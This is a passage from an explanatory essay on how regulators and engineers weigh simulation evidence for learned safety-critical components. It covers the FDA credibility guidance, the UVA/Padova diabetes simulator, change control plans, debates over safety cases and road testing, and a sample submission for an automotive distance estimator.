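A statistical test could still contribute if the system includes a monitor to catch the learned component's failures. Suppose the component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and an independent conventional monitor misses one in 100,000 of those failures. The combined rate is one in a billion hours. Demonstrating the component's failure rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which 100 simulators could complete in less than two weeks. The applicant would then have to show that the monitor works well enough in the situations where the component fails.

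### Medical devices and the diabetes simulator

The FDA's 2023 guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* ties the amount of evidence for a model to the risk of relying on it. This risk depends on how much the simulation influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that helps to choose a physical test needs less support than one that replaces the test. The guidance is nonbinding and sets no general probability or confidence level.

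It applies to models built from physical or biological mechanisms, not to standalone machine-learning models. An engineer could therefore use it to justify a mechanistic simulator for testing a learned controller, but would need other evidence for the controller itself.

The diabetes simulator came well before this guidance. The FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of algorithms that read a glucose sensor and control an insulin pump. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built it to test these algorithms. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual people: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator also models sensor errors and how pumps deliver insulin.

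Simulation suited this case for several reasons. The researchers had data from real people to build the model, and their virtual population covered the observed variation in important aspects of metabolism, which a small group of animals could not. The decision was also limited, because an algorithm that did well in simulation still had to go through clinical trials. Kovatchev and colleagues warned that good simulated results do not guarantee good results in patients, and they saw the simulator mainly as a way to reject poor algorithms and test extreme situations.

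The simulator had limits even within its purpose. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes an update that improved the model of low blood sugar, the main danger when an algorithm gives too much insulin, and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar.

Keeping all 300 virtual people safe also does not automatically support a statistical claim, because they are a fixed group and a developer who tests version after version on them can tune the algorithm to their particular responses. If they were independent random draws, the same result would show, with 95% confidence, that the algorithm is safe for at least 99% of the simulated population.

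The distance estimator is a harder case than the glucose sensor, which returns a single number every few minutes and has errors that researchers can describe with a fairly simple model. The estimator's network takes in whole camera images and may react to details that the simulator's designers never considered.

The FDA has separate guidance for changes to AI-enabled devices. In a "predetermined change control plan", which a 2022 law provides for, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. For a statistical test, the plan could fix the contract, the required probability and the division of the permitted error before retraining begins.

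### How much weight simulation should carry

Supporters of quantified simulation evidence want approval to depend on a stated probability and confidence level, as in the regulation that Vin and colleagues imagined. Everyone can then see what the manufacturer has to achieve. Simulation also makes the necessary number of tests practical. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) notes that simulation can cover millions of miles and situations too dangerous to try with real cars, but presents virtual tests as a supplement to physical ones.

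Supporters of safety cases reply that the number has little meaning without its assumptions. The same estimator can meet or miss its limit depending on the share of night driving, and the confidence level does not account for errors in the simulator. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft UN rules as based on a safety case rather than a single performance metric. Guidance from the University of York similarly states that developers must validate a simulator before it can contribute significantly to a safety case, and that some vehicle tests will always be necessary because simulation is poorly suited to unknown causes of failure.

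A safety case can list every assumption and still leave the manufacturer to decide what counts as safe enough. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" is insufficient without objective criteria. It also called for independent assessment, so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". Neither demand requires approval by simulation alone, but a safety case with a fixed contract and a required probability would be easier to check.

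Others hold that only real-world driving can show whether a system is safe, because only real traffic includes every situation that can occur on the road. Consumer Reports notes that crash counts alone aren't enough for an informed evaluation, and wants companies to also report the miles driven with the system active.

The objection to evidence from public-road driving is that it arrives late. It can take hundreds of millions of miles to establish a useful bound on deaths, and during that time the public bears the risk and the developer may replace the software. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes public-road testing as necessary but ineffective for covering rare, complex incidents.

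The European rules combine the three kinds of evidence in sequence. Simulation and physical tests support the initial approval. The manufacturer then reports yearly on events per hour or kilometre and has to show that performance in service is consistent with the earlier assessment. This seems the most reasonable arrangement, but it works better for crashes than for the distance contract, because a car on the road rarely has the true distance to compare with the estimate. The estimator could therefore violate its contract many times without anyone noticing.

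### What a submission should contain

The following contents would let an assessor check the simulation evidence for the distance estimator. They go beyond what any one of these rules requires. The example assumes that 10% of driving is at night.

| Part of the submission | Entry for the distance estimator |
|---|---|
| Contract | In every frame of a 10-second run, the error is at most 2 metres if the vehicle ahead is 5 to 60 metres away and visibility exceeds 100 metres. The braking code's 3-metre margin explains the tolerance. |
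| Distribution and its source | The scenario program, the driving records behind its probabilities, and the mix of scenes that remained after rejection. Vacuous runs appear separately. |
| Simulator validation | Matched track or road tests, the size of the simulation gap, and the conditions that these tests did not cover. |
| Method fixed in advance | 6,100 independent closed-loop runs with at most 43 violations, judged by a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence. |
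| All tests run | Every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, with its share of the permitted error. Crashed and unfinished runs count as violations. |

If this was the only final test and the estimator passed, the engineer can claim with 99% confidence that version 7 of the distance network satisfies its contract in at least 99% of closed-loop runs drawn from version 3 of the scenario program in version 5 of the simulator. A claim about real roads needs a lower percentage to allow for the gap between simulation and reality, and evidence for that allowance.
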